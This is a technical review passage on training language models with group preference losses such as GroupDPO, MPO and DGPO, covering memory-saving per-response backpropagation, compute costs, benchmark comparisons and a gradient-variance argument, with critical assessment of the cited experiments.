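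A training step has a forward pass and a backward pass. The forward pass runs a response through the network's layers to compute its log-probability. The backward pass goes back through the layers to compute how each parameter affected the loss, and it needs the intermediate values from the forward pass, called *activations*.

In a group loss, the gradient from each response depends on the scores of the others. The usual implementation therefore runs a forward pass on every response, combines the scores into one loss and runs a single backward pass. The GPU has to hold the activations for the whole group until that backward pass. Ordinary DPO has the same dependence, but only between two responses.

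A typical 7-billion-parameter model has 32 layers, with a hidden state of 4,096 numbers for each token at each layer. At two bytes per number, storing these takes about 2.1 gigabytes for a response of 8,192 tokens, the longest that Leng and colleagues allowed. Sixteen such responses take about 34 gigabytes, even with *gradient checkpointing*, which saves memory by storing only some activations and recomputing the rest during the backward pass. The GPU must also hold the weights, their gradients, the optimiser's state and the model's predictions over the whole vocabulary. In the main experiments of Leng and colleagues, the joint version of every group loss ran out of memory.

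### Backpropagating one response at a time

The method of Leng and colleagues, GroupDPO, separates the calculation of the pushes from the backward pass. For each optimiser step, it works as follows:

1. Run every response through the policy without storing activations, and compute its score $\tilde u_i$.
2. Use the scores to compute each response's gradient coefficient $c_i$, from the formulas in the section on gradients. Treat these coefficients as fixed numbers.
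3. Run one response through the policy again, this time storing activations. Backpropagate $c_i\,u_i(\theta)$, add the result to the running gradient and free the memory.
4. Repeat the third step for the remaining responses, then update the parameters.

The quantity that the method backpropagates is a *surrogate loss*, which stands in for the group loss when computing the gradient:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{sur}}(\theta)=\sum_i c_i\,u_i(\theta).$$

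To see that the gradient is exact, write the group loss as a function $\phi$ of the scores. The chain rule gives

$$\nabla_\theta\,\phi\big(u_1(\theta),\dots,u_G(\theta)\big)=\sum_i\frac{\partial\phi}{\partial u_i}\,\nabla_\theta u_i(\theta).$$

The surrogate's coefficients are constants, so its gradient is $\sum_i c_i\nabla_\theta u_i(\theta)$. At the parameters used in the first step, each $c_i$ equals $\partial\phi/\partial u_i$, so this gradient equals $\nabla_\theta\phi$. If a batch contains several prompts, developers divide each coefficient by the number of prompts. An NLL term needs no coefficient computed from the other responses, so developers can add it to each positive's own loss.

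The earlier group of four had positives with scores of 1 and 0 and negatives with scores of 0.5 and −1.5. Suppose the policy has a single parameter, and increasing it changes the four scores at rates of 2, 1, 1 and −1. For the set loss, the calculation is:

| Response | Coefficient | Rate of change of score | Contribution to gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive at 1 | −0.245 | 2 | −0.490 |
| Positive at 0 | −0.090 | 1 | −0.090 |
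| Negative at 0.5 | 0.295 | 1 | 0.295 |
| Negative at −1.5 | 0.040 | −1 | −0.040 |
| Total | 0 | | −0.325 |

Differentiating the set loss directly also gives −0.325. The method never needs more than one row's activations at a time.

The match holds only at the current parameters. Raising the parameter by 0.01 lowers both the set loss and the surrogate by 0.0032, but raising it by 1 lowers the set loss by 0.225 and the surrogate by 0.325. Developers therefore need to recompute the coefficients before every update, even when they make several updates on one batch of responses. If the network uses dropout, which randomly switches off parts of it during training, both passes need to switch off the same parts.

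Leng and colleagues compared the method's gradients with those of the joint pass, using a 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3 model and random tokens as data. They tested four group losses, two optimisers and two learning rates, with groups of two, four and eight. In 15 of the 16 combinations of loss, optimiser and learning rate, the cosine similarity between the two gradients at the first step was above 0.98 for every group size. In the other combination, it fell to 0.96, an angle of 16 degrees.

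They attribute the differences to 16-bit arithmetic and the order of the calculations. This is plausible, because the optimiser and learning rate cannot affect the first gradient, yet the low value occurred for only one of the four combinations that used the all-pairs loss. Repeating the calculations in 32-bit arithmetic would test the explanation directly. After ten steps with AdamW at a learning rate of $10^{-5}$, the two versions of a parameter typically differed by about 3 to 4 millionths, whereas ten such steps can move a parameter by roughly 100 millionths.

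### Cost in computation and memory

The all-pairs loss has another low-memory implementation. Because it is an average of pairwise losses, developers can split each group into pairs and process them in turn. In a balanced group of $G$ responses, each of the $G/2$ positives is paired with each of the $G/2$ negatives. This gives $G^2/4$ pairs, and the policy has to process each response $G/2$ times. The set, mean-margin and one-against-many losses cannot be computed this way because they do not break up into pairs.

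The table below compares the compute the three approaches use, measured in forward passes over one response. A backward pass is assumed to take twice as much compute as a forward pass, and gradient checkpointing is assumed to add one more forward pass.

| Group size | Pairs | Joint pass | GroupDPO | Expansion into pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 16 | 20 | 32 |
| 8 | 16 | 32 | 40 | 128 |
| 16 | 64 | 64 | 80 | 512 |

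By this count, compared with the joint pass, GroupDPO does 25 percent more work at every group size, and expansion into pairs does eight times as much work for a group of 16. GroupDPO still uses every pair to compute the coefficients for the all-pairs loss, but this requires only arithmetic on scores it has already computed.

The same quadratic growth affects DPO for protein language models, which learn from laboratory measurements of many protein sequences. *g-DPO* clusters similar sequences and drops redundant pairs. On three protein engineering tasks, it converged at least 1.8 times as fast as standard DPO, with statistically indistinguishable performance. Pruning changes the training data, whereas GroupDPO computes the gradient of the original loss.

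Leng and colleagues measured the memory use and speed of all three approaches with the all-pairs loss on a single 80-gigabyte H100 GPU, using 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 and 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3 models. The joint pass's memory use rose rapidly with group size, and it often ran out of memory with large groups or long responses. Expansion into pairs kept memory use fairly steady but was much slower. GroupDPO's memory use stayed nearly constant across group sizes, and each step took modestly longer than with the joint pass.

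These memory figures cover activations and gradients, not the parameters or the optimiser's state, so the GPU still needs room for the model. GroupDPO's memory use does not grow with group size, but it does depend on how many responses the developer processes at once. Since the responses in a group no longer have to stay together, developers can put short ones in the same batch and waste less computation on padding.

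The main drawback is the extra forward pass, which a developer with small groups and short responses may not need. The surrogate also lacks the group loss's full second-order information, which describes how the gradient changes as the parameters change. In the one-parameter example, the surrogate is a straight line, so it overestimates how much the loss falls after a large step. This does not matter for AdamW or Muon, which use only gradients, but an optimiser that relies on curvature could behave differently. The surrogate's value is also not a useful measure of progress. In the group of four it is −0.157, while the set loss is 0.408. Developers can compute the true loss from the scores in the first forward pass with almost no extra computation.

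## Does training on groups give better models?

Models trained on groups of responses usually score up to about four points higher than models trained on one random pair per prompt. Much of that gap disappears when DPO trains on the best and worst responses instead of a random pair. The largest reported gains come from experiments that changed the training data as well as the loss.

### Four group losses under one setup

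Leng and colleagues ran the most controlled comparison. They trained each of three models with pairwise DPO and with four group losses, using the same prompts, 128 prompts per step and 1,139 steps. The group losses used eight positives and eight negatives per prompt for the 4- and 7-billion-parameter models, and four of each for the 32-billion-parameter model. Pairwise DPO used one random positive and one random negative. Another baseline trained the models only to imitate the positives. All the preference losses in the table include an NLL term.

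The scores are averages over 15 benchmarks in mathematics, reasoning, coding and instruction following. Gemma's average omits two mathematics competitions that were too hard for it.

| Training | Gemma 3 4B | Olmo 3 7B | Olmo 3.1 32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond SFT | 27.9 | 39.0 | 47.3 |
| Imitating the positives | 29.8 | 42.7 | 52.2 |
| DPO, random pair | 32.8 | 48.5 | 56.5 |
| DPO, best against worst | 31.7 | 50.5 | 58.4 |
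| Mean-margin | 32.0 | 51.2 | 57.5 |
| Set loss | 32.3 | 51.7 | 58.8 |
| All-pairs | 31.8 | 52.0 | 59.6 |
| One-against-many, averaged | 32.8 | 50.9 | 58.4 |

The group losses beat random-pair DPO by 2.4 to 3.5 points on the 7B model and by 1.0 to 3.1 points on the 32B model. On Gemma, the best group loss only ties with random-pair DPO. The Gemma results therefore do not support Leng and colleagues' conclusion that groups consistently beat single pairs.

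DPO on the best and worst responses is a stronger baseline, and it needs almost no extra compute because the reward model has already scored every response. The group losses beat it by 0.4 to 1.5 points on the 7B model. On the 32B model, their scores range from 0.9 points below it to 1.2 above. The 7B comparison also favours the group losses, because their scores are the best from four values of $\beta$, while the best-against-worst result is for $\beta=2$ only. At that value, the mean-margin loss scores 49.8, below the 50.5 for best-against-worst DPO.

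Most of the improvement is in mathematics. On the 32B model, the average over six mathematics benchmarks rises from 52.8 with random-pair DPO to between 57.7 and 59.8 with the group losses. On the other nine benchmarks, random-pair DPO averages 59.0 and the group losses average 57.3 to 59.5, but only the all-pairs loss beats random-pair DPO. Best-against-worst DPO reaches 59.4 in mathematics, so choosing a better pair gives nearly all of that gain. The choice of checkpoints may also favour mathematics, because Leng and colleagues compared the checkpoint that did best on mathematics during training with the last one and reported whichever scored higher.

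The choice of group loss made little difference once $\beta$ was tuned. The four losses scored within 1.1 points of one another on the 7B model and 2.1 on the 32B model. $\beta$ had a much larger effect. On the 7B model, raising it from 2 to 15 lowered the all-pairs score from 52.0 to 45.6 and the one-against-many score from 50.9 to 43.8. Random-pair DPO, all-pairs and one-against-many all did best at the lowest value tested, so an even lower $\beta$ might have improved their scores.

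### How many responses are enough?

Leng and colleagues also trained the 7B model on smaller groups. For each loss, they kept the $\beta$ that had worked best with 16 responses. With two responses, every group loss reduces to pairwise DPO, so the first column below gives random-pair DPO's score at the same $\beta$.

| Loss | $\beta$ | 2 responses | 4 responses | 8 responses | 16 responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
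| Mean-margin | 15 | 43.3 | 45.4 | 49.8 | 51.2 |
| Set loss | 5 | 46.5 | 49.4 | 50.9 | 51.7 |
| All-pairs | 2 | 48.5 | 50.6 | 51.7 | 52.0 |
| One-against-many, averaged | 2 | 48.5 | 50.9 | 51.8 | 50.9 |

Most of the improvement comes from increasing the group size to eight responses. Going from eight to 16 adds 1.4 points for the mean-margin loss and less than one point for the set and all-pairs losses, and it lowers the score for the one-against-many loss. Leng and colleagues suggest that additional comparisons bring diminishing returns and more noise. Larger groups also include more middling responses, whose labels are less reliable.

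The mean-margin row exaggerates the benefit of large groups, because $\beta=15$ works poorly for small ones. With four responses, this loss does worse than random-pair DPO does at its best $\beta$. Between four and eight responses, the score on one benchmark, BBH (a collection of reasoning tasks), rises by about 22 points, which accounts for roughly a third of the increase in the average.

The gain from two to four responses may be smaller than the table suggests. If the smaller groups contain the top few and bottom few responses, the comparable group of two is the best and worst response, not a random pair. DPO trained on the best and worst responses scores 50.5 at $\beta=2$, almost the same as the all-pairs loss with four responses. The all-pairs loss gains another 1.4 points from four to 16 responses.

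Gupta and colleagues found a similar pattern with MPO, their set loss. When they trained Llama 3 8B Instruct on its own responses, its win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose as the number of responses per prompt went from two to eight.

### Online training on mathematics

Leng and colleagues' online experiment trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 base model with eight responses per problem. DPO on a single pair scored an average of 45.7 over six mathematics benchmarks. The group losses all scored higher, with 46.6 for the all-pairs loss, 47.3 for the one-against-many loss, and 47.6 for both the mean-margin and set losses. Training only to imitate the correct answers scored 43.1.

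These leads of 0.9 to 1.9 points are small given how the researchers chose checkpoints. They tested each model every five steps of a 100-step run and reported the highest score, so each figure is the best of about 20. The gains also vary across benchmarks. AMC23, a small set of competition problems, accounts for about a third of the set loss's lead and all of the all-pairs loss's lead. On MATH500, only the one-against-many loss beat DPO.

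Using groups adds relatively little compute in this setting, because the policy already has to generate several responses to find a right one and a wrong one. Training on all eight makes use of responses that pairwise DPO would discard.

The experiment did not include GRPO, the usual method for this kind of training. Gupta and colleagues ran GRPO as a baseline for MPO, but on fixed responses written by other models. Mistral's length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose from 8.4 percent before preference training to 10.1 percent after GRPO, and Llama 3's rose from 6.2 to 8.2 percent. This is a poor test of GRPO, which is designed for responses that the policy has just written. Neither study shows whether a group loss beats GRPO for the same amount of computation.

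### Chat results for MPO

The next table compares Gupta and colleagues' main results with those of Meng and colleagues, who introduced SimPO. The figures are length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2. Models in the two base columns trained on UltraFeedback, which has four rated responses per prompt. Models in the two Instruct columns trained on responses from the starting model.

| Method | Mistral 7B base | Llama 3 8B base | Mistral 7B Instruct | Llama 3 8B Instruct |
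|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, Meng and colleagues | 15.1 | 18.2 | 26.8 | 40.3 |
| DPO, Gupta and colleagues | 16.6 | 16.9 | – | – |
| Best response against the other three | 15.2 | 17.3 | – | – |
| MPO | 18.4 | 18.4 | 28.2 | 49.0 |
| W-MPO | 20.3 | 20.1 | 29.5 | 52.1 |
| SimPO, Meng and colleagues | 21.5 | 22.0 | 32.1 | 44.7 |

In the base columns, MPO's win rates are 1.8 and 1.5 points higher than those of Gupta and colleagues' own DPO runs. Each win rate has a standard error of about one point, so this is weak evidence that MPO is better. On Arena-Hard, a set of 500 technical questions, the two methods score almost the same. DPO scores 12.7 and 18.5 percent, and MPO scores 13.2 and 18.4 percent.

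SimPO, which uses only one pair per prompt, has the highest score in three of the four columns. Gupta and colleagues copied many baselines from the SimPO paper but left SimPO out of their main tables. They compared it separately with a version of MPO that has no reference model, and report that this group method did better on both Instruct models. That comparison is more informative about the effect of grouping, because both methods score responses without a reference model.

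Using several negatives did not help when the best response was the only positive. This one-against-many setup scored 1.4 points below DPO on Mistral and 0.4 above it on Llama. It treats the second-best of the four responses as a negative, even when it is nearly as good as the best. Leng and colleagues' version did better, but it used eight positives, so the second-best response was never a negative.

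### Were the on-policy baselines comparable?

The most striking result in the table is MPO's 49.0 percent on Llama 3 Instruct, 8.7 points above DPO. But the DPO score comes from the SimPO paper, which used different training data. There, Meng and colleagues sampled five responses per prompt at a temperature of 0.8, ranked them with the PairRM model, and trained on the best and the worst. For MPO, Gupta and colleagues sampled five responses at a temperature of 1.0, scored them with a Skywork reward model, and kept the best two and the worst two.

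The reward model could explain much of the gap. Meng and colleagues found that ranking the responses with a stronger reward model improved their results significantly. Sun and colleagues, also cited in the earlier comparison of pairwise variants, reached 46.8 percent with DPO on Llama 3 8B Instruct. That is 6.5 points above the score that Gupta and colleagues copied and only 2.2 points below MPO's. To measure the effect of grouping, Gupta and colleagues would need to train DPO on their own Skywork-scored responses.

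The same problem affects their three-round test, which compared MPO with Self-Play Preference Optimization (SPPO), another method that trains in rounds:

| | Mistral 7B, SPPO | Mistral 7B, MPO | Llama 3 8B, SPPO | Llama 3 8B, MPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Round 1 | 24.8 | 26.0 | 31.7 | 44.6 |
| Round 2 | 26.9 | 28.2 | 35.2 | 49.0 |
| Round 3 | 28.5 | 33.4 | 38.8 | 53.8 |

The SPPO scores also come from the SPPO paper, which appeared before the Skywork paper. In a more useful comparison within MPO, three rounds of training, with the prompts split among them, gave win rates about five points higher than a single round on all the prompts. The learning rates differed slightly, but new responses seem to have helped at least as much as grouping did in the base experiments.

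### Is the gain from W-MPO real?

W-MPO gives more influence to responses whose ratings are far from the average. It beats plain MPO in all four columns, by 1.3 to 3.1 points. Both methods use the same data, so the copied baselines don't affect these comparisons.

The size of the gain is still hard to explain, because training with the published code and recommended settings barely changes the weights, so the policy should stay almost the same.

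Another experiment by Gupta and colleagues, which varied the scale of the ratings on the Mistral base model, raises the same doubt. At the smallest scale, 0.01, a rating five points from the average adds at most 0.05 to a response's score, so W-MPO is nearly identical to MPO. Yet W-MPO's win rate there was 14.4 percent, compared with 18.4 percent for MPO. Either win rates can differ by four points between runs with nearly identical losses, or something else changed between the experiments. Either way, a gain of two or three points is not good evidence for the weighting.

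### Reasoning results for DGPO

The evidence for log-sum-exp grouping is weakest in *DGPO*, which trains on mathematics problems and their reversed versions. The table compares Qwen3-1.7B-Base before training, after DGPO, and after DGPO without the extra network that estimates consistency.

| Benchmark | Before | DGPO | Without the extra network |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME-25 | 0.0 | 10.0 | 0.0 |
| GPQA | 28.3 | 28.8 | 27.8 |
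| Math 500 | 45.8 | 46.6 | 45.0 |
| Gaokao MathQA | 33.6 | 35.0 | 33.0 |
| Hard geometry | 2.3 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| Average | 22.0 | 24.7 | 21.8 |

Grouping alone gave no gain. The model trained without the extra network still used the log-sum-exp over each group, but its average was slightly below that of the untrained model.

Even the full method's gain depends mostly on three problems. AIME-25 has 30 problems, so 10 percent means three correct answers, and those three account for 2.0 of the 2.7 points gained. On the other four benchmarks, DGPO averages 28.4, while β-DPO, a pairwise method, averages 28.6. The gain for the ordinary Qwen3-1.7B also depends mostly on a few AIME problems. Its average rose from 27.5 to 30.9, and four more correct AIME answers account for 2.7 of those 3.4 points.

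Over three runs on the base model, DGPO averaged 6.7 percent on AIME-25, or two of the 30 problems. The paper reports a standard deviation of 11.1 percentage points, which is impossible for three runs with that average. However, 11.1 would be the variance if the runs solved three, two and one problems. If the paper reported the variance instead, the main table shows the best of the three runs.

Ordinary fine-tuning of the same base model on solutions to the reversed problems averaged 25.2, slightly better than DGPO. Fine-tuning allowed sequences of up to 11,000 tokens, while DGPO's limit of 1,000 probably cut many solutions short.

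The DGPO experiment is also a limited test of training on groups of good and bad answers, because most of its negatives are correct solutions to a different question. The policy can learn to distinguish them from the positives by checking which question they address, without learning to detect reasoning errors.

### More data for each prompt

A group of 16 gives the policy eight times as many responses to learn from as a pair. Leng and colleagues matched the number of prompts and steps but not the amount of computation, so extra data could explain much of their result. Running random-pair DPO for eight passes, with new pairs each time, would be a useful comparison.

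The NLL term adds to the difference because, with groups of 16, it trains the policy to imitate eight good responses per prompt, compared with one in pairwise DPO. Without this term, no group loss beat pairwise DPO by more than 0.3 points on the 7B model at $\beta=2$, even at its best checkpoint. Imitation alone cannot explain the results, since training only on the positives scored 42.7, well below random-pair DPO. But the extra examples may help when combined with a contrastive loss. To test this, researchers could keep one random pair in the DPO loss and apply the NLL term to all eight positives.

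The online results are better evidence that the contrastive part of the loss itself benefits from training on groups, because the group losses beat DPO by 0.6 to 3.1 points without any NLL term.

Gupta and colleagues compared MPO with DPO on Mistral 7B, first with equal numbers of training responses and then with equal training time. MPO trained on 25 percent of the data had a higher length-controlled win rate than DPO trained on 50 percent. Both runs used the same number of responses, because MPO used four per prompt and DPO two. MPO was also ahead at every point in the comparison by training time. These results suggest that extra responses to the same prompt can help more than extra prompts, but they come from a single model, and the differences may be no larger than the variation between runs.

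### Less noisy gradients

Leng and colleagues prove that the all-pairs loss has a less noisy gradient than random-pair DPO, which picks one positive and one negative from the group, with every pair equally likely. For a fixed policy and group, the expected random-pair gradient equals the all-pairs gradient, so using all the pairs removes only the noise from the random choice. Statisticians call this Rao–Blackwellisation.

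Write $g_{\text{pair}}$ for the gradient from one random pair, $g_{\text{all}}$ for the all-pairs gradient and $\mu$ for their common average over all prompts and groups. The variance splits into two parts:

$$\mathbb{E}\|g_{\text{pair}}-\mu\|^2=\mathbb{E}\|g_{\text{all}}-\mu\|^2+\mathbb{E}\|g_{\text{pair}}-g_{\text{all}}\|^2.$$

The last term is the noise from choosing a pair. It cannot be negative, so the all-pairs gradient never has the larger variance.

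Suppose a policy has one parameter and there are two equally common prompts, each with two positive and two negative responses. The four pairs for the first prompt have gradients of 1, 2, 4 and 5, and those for the second have −1, 0, 2 and 3. The all-pairs gradient, which averages over the four pairs, is 3 for the first prompt and 1 for the second, so its mean is 2 and its variance is 1. Using one random pair instead adds 2.5 to the variance, for a total of 3.5.

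The proof compares the methods on the same number of prompts. At equal computation the result can reverse, because pairwise training can cover more prompts. Let $V$ be the variance of the all-pairs gradient and $W$ the extra variance from choosing a pair. One group of $G$ responses costs about as much as $G/2$ pairs from different prompts. Averaging those pairs gives a variance of $2(V+W)/G$, which is lower than $V$ when

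$$W<\left(\frac G2-1\right)V.$$

With $V=1$ and $W=2.5$, a group of four has a variance of 1, while two pairs from different prompts have a variance of 1.75, so the group is less noisy. A group of 16 still has a variance of 1, but eight pairs from different prompts have only 0.44. At equal computation, groups of 16 are less noisy only if the choice of pair adds more than seven times the variance of the all-pairs gradient. This may be one reason why large groups bring diminishing returns. It also fits the earlier finding that GRPO works almost as well with groups of two as with groups of 16.

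This argument assumes that more prompts are available. Using the whole group is more attractive if prompts are scarce, or if generating and rating responses costs more than training on them.

Measurements by Leng and colleagues are consistent with the proof. The all-pairs gradient was smaller and steadier than the random-pair DPO gradient, although they note that gradient size does not directly measure variance. All four group losses also produced larger margins at the same $\beta$. Lower noise can have this effect with an optimiser such as AdamW, which divides each update by the typical size of recent gradients. Noise makes those gradients larger, which shrinks the useful part of the update. Every method used the same learning rate, so a higher rate might have let random-pair DPO partly catch up.

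The proof does not apply to best-against-worst DPO, which makes no random choice within the group. That method scored two points higher than random-pair DPO on both Olmo models, so the choice of pair affects more than noise. The proof also does not cover the set, mean-margin or one-against-many losses, because their expected gradients differ from that of random-pair DPO.

### The form of the group loss

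The way a loss combines responses is probably not the main source of the gains. In the GroupDPO results, the four group losses differ only slightly at tuned values of $\beta$, and none is best on all three models. S-DPO's lead over DPO on separate pairs in recommendation is also small.

These experiments are a weak test of log-sum-exp, however, because their settings often keep it close to a plain average. At $\beta=2$, GroupDPO's scores usually divide the gradient almost equally among the responses. Gupta and colleagues used $\beta=0.01$ with log-ratios summed over the whole response, so even a difference of 40 between two responses' log-ratios gives them 60 and 40 percent of the gradient. MPO's results are therefore little evidence of what happens when one response receives nearly all of the gradient.

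The losses perform differently at high $\beta$. On the 7B model at $\beta=15$, the mean-margin loss scored 51.2, while the set loss scored 44.9 and the all-pairs loss 45.6. The set loss may have done worse because its gradient concentrated on a few responses, but that cannot be the whole explanation, since pairwise DPO also fell to 43.3 and has only one response on each side. Averaging the scores first may also protect the mean-margin loss from unusual individual responses, whose effect a high $\beta$ would otherwise magnify. Varying the aggregation temperature at fixed $\beta$ could distinguish the two explanations.
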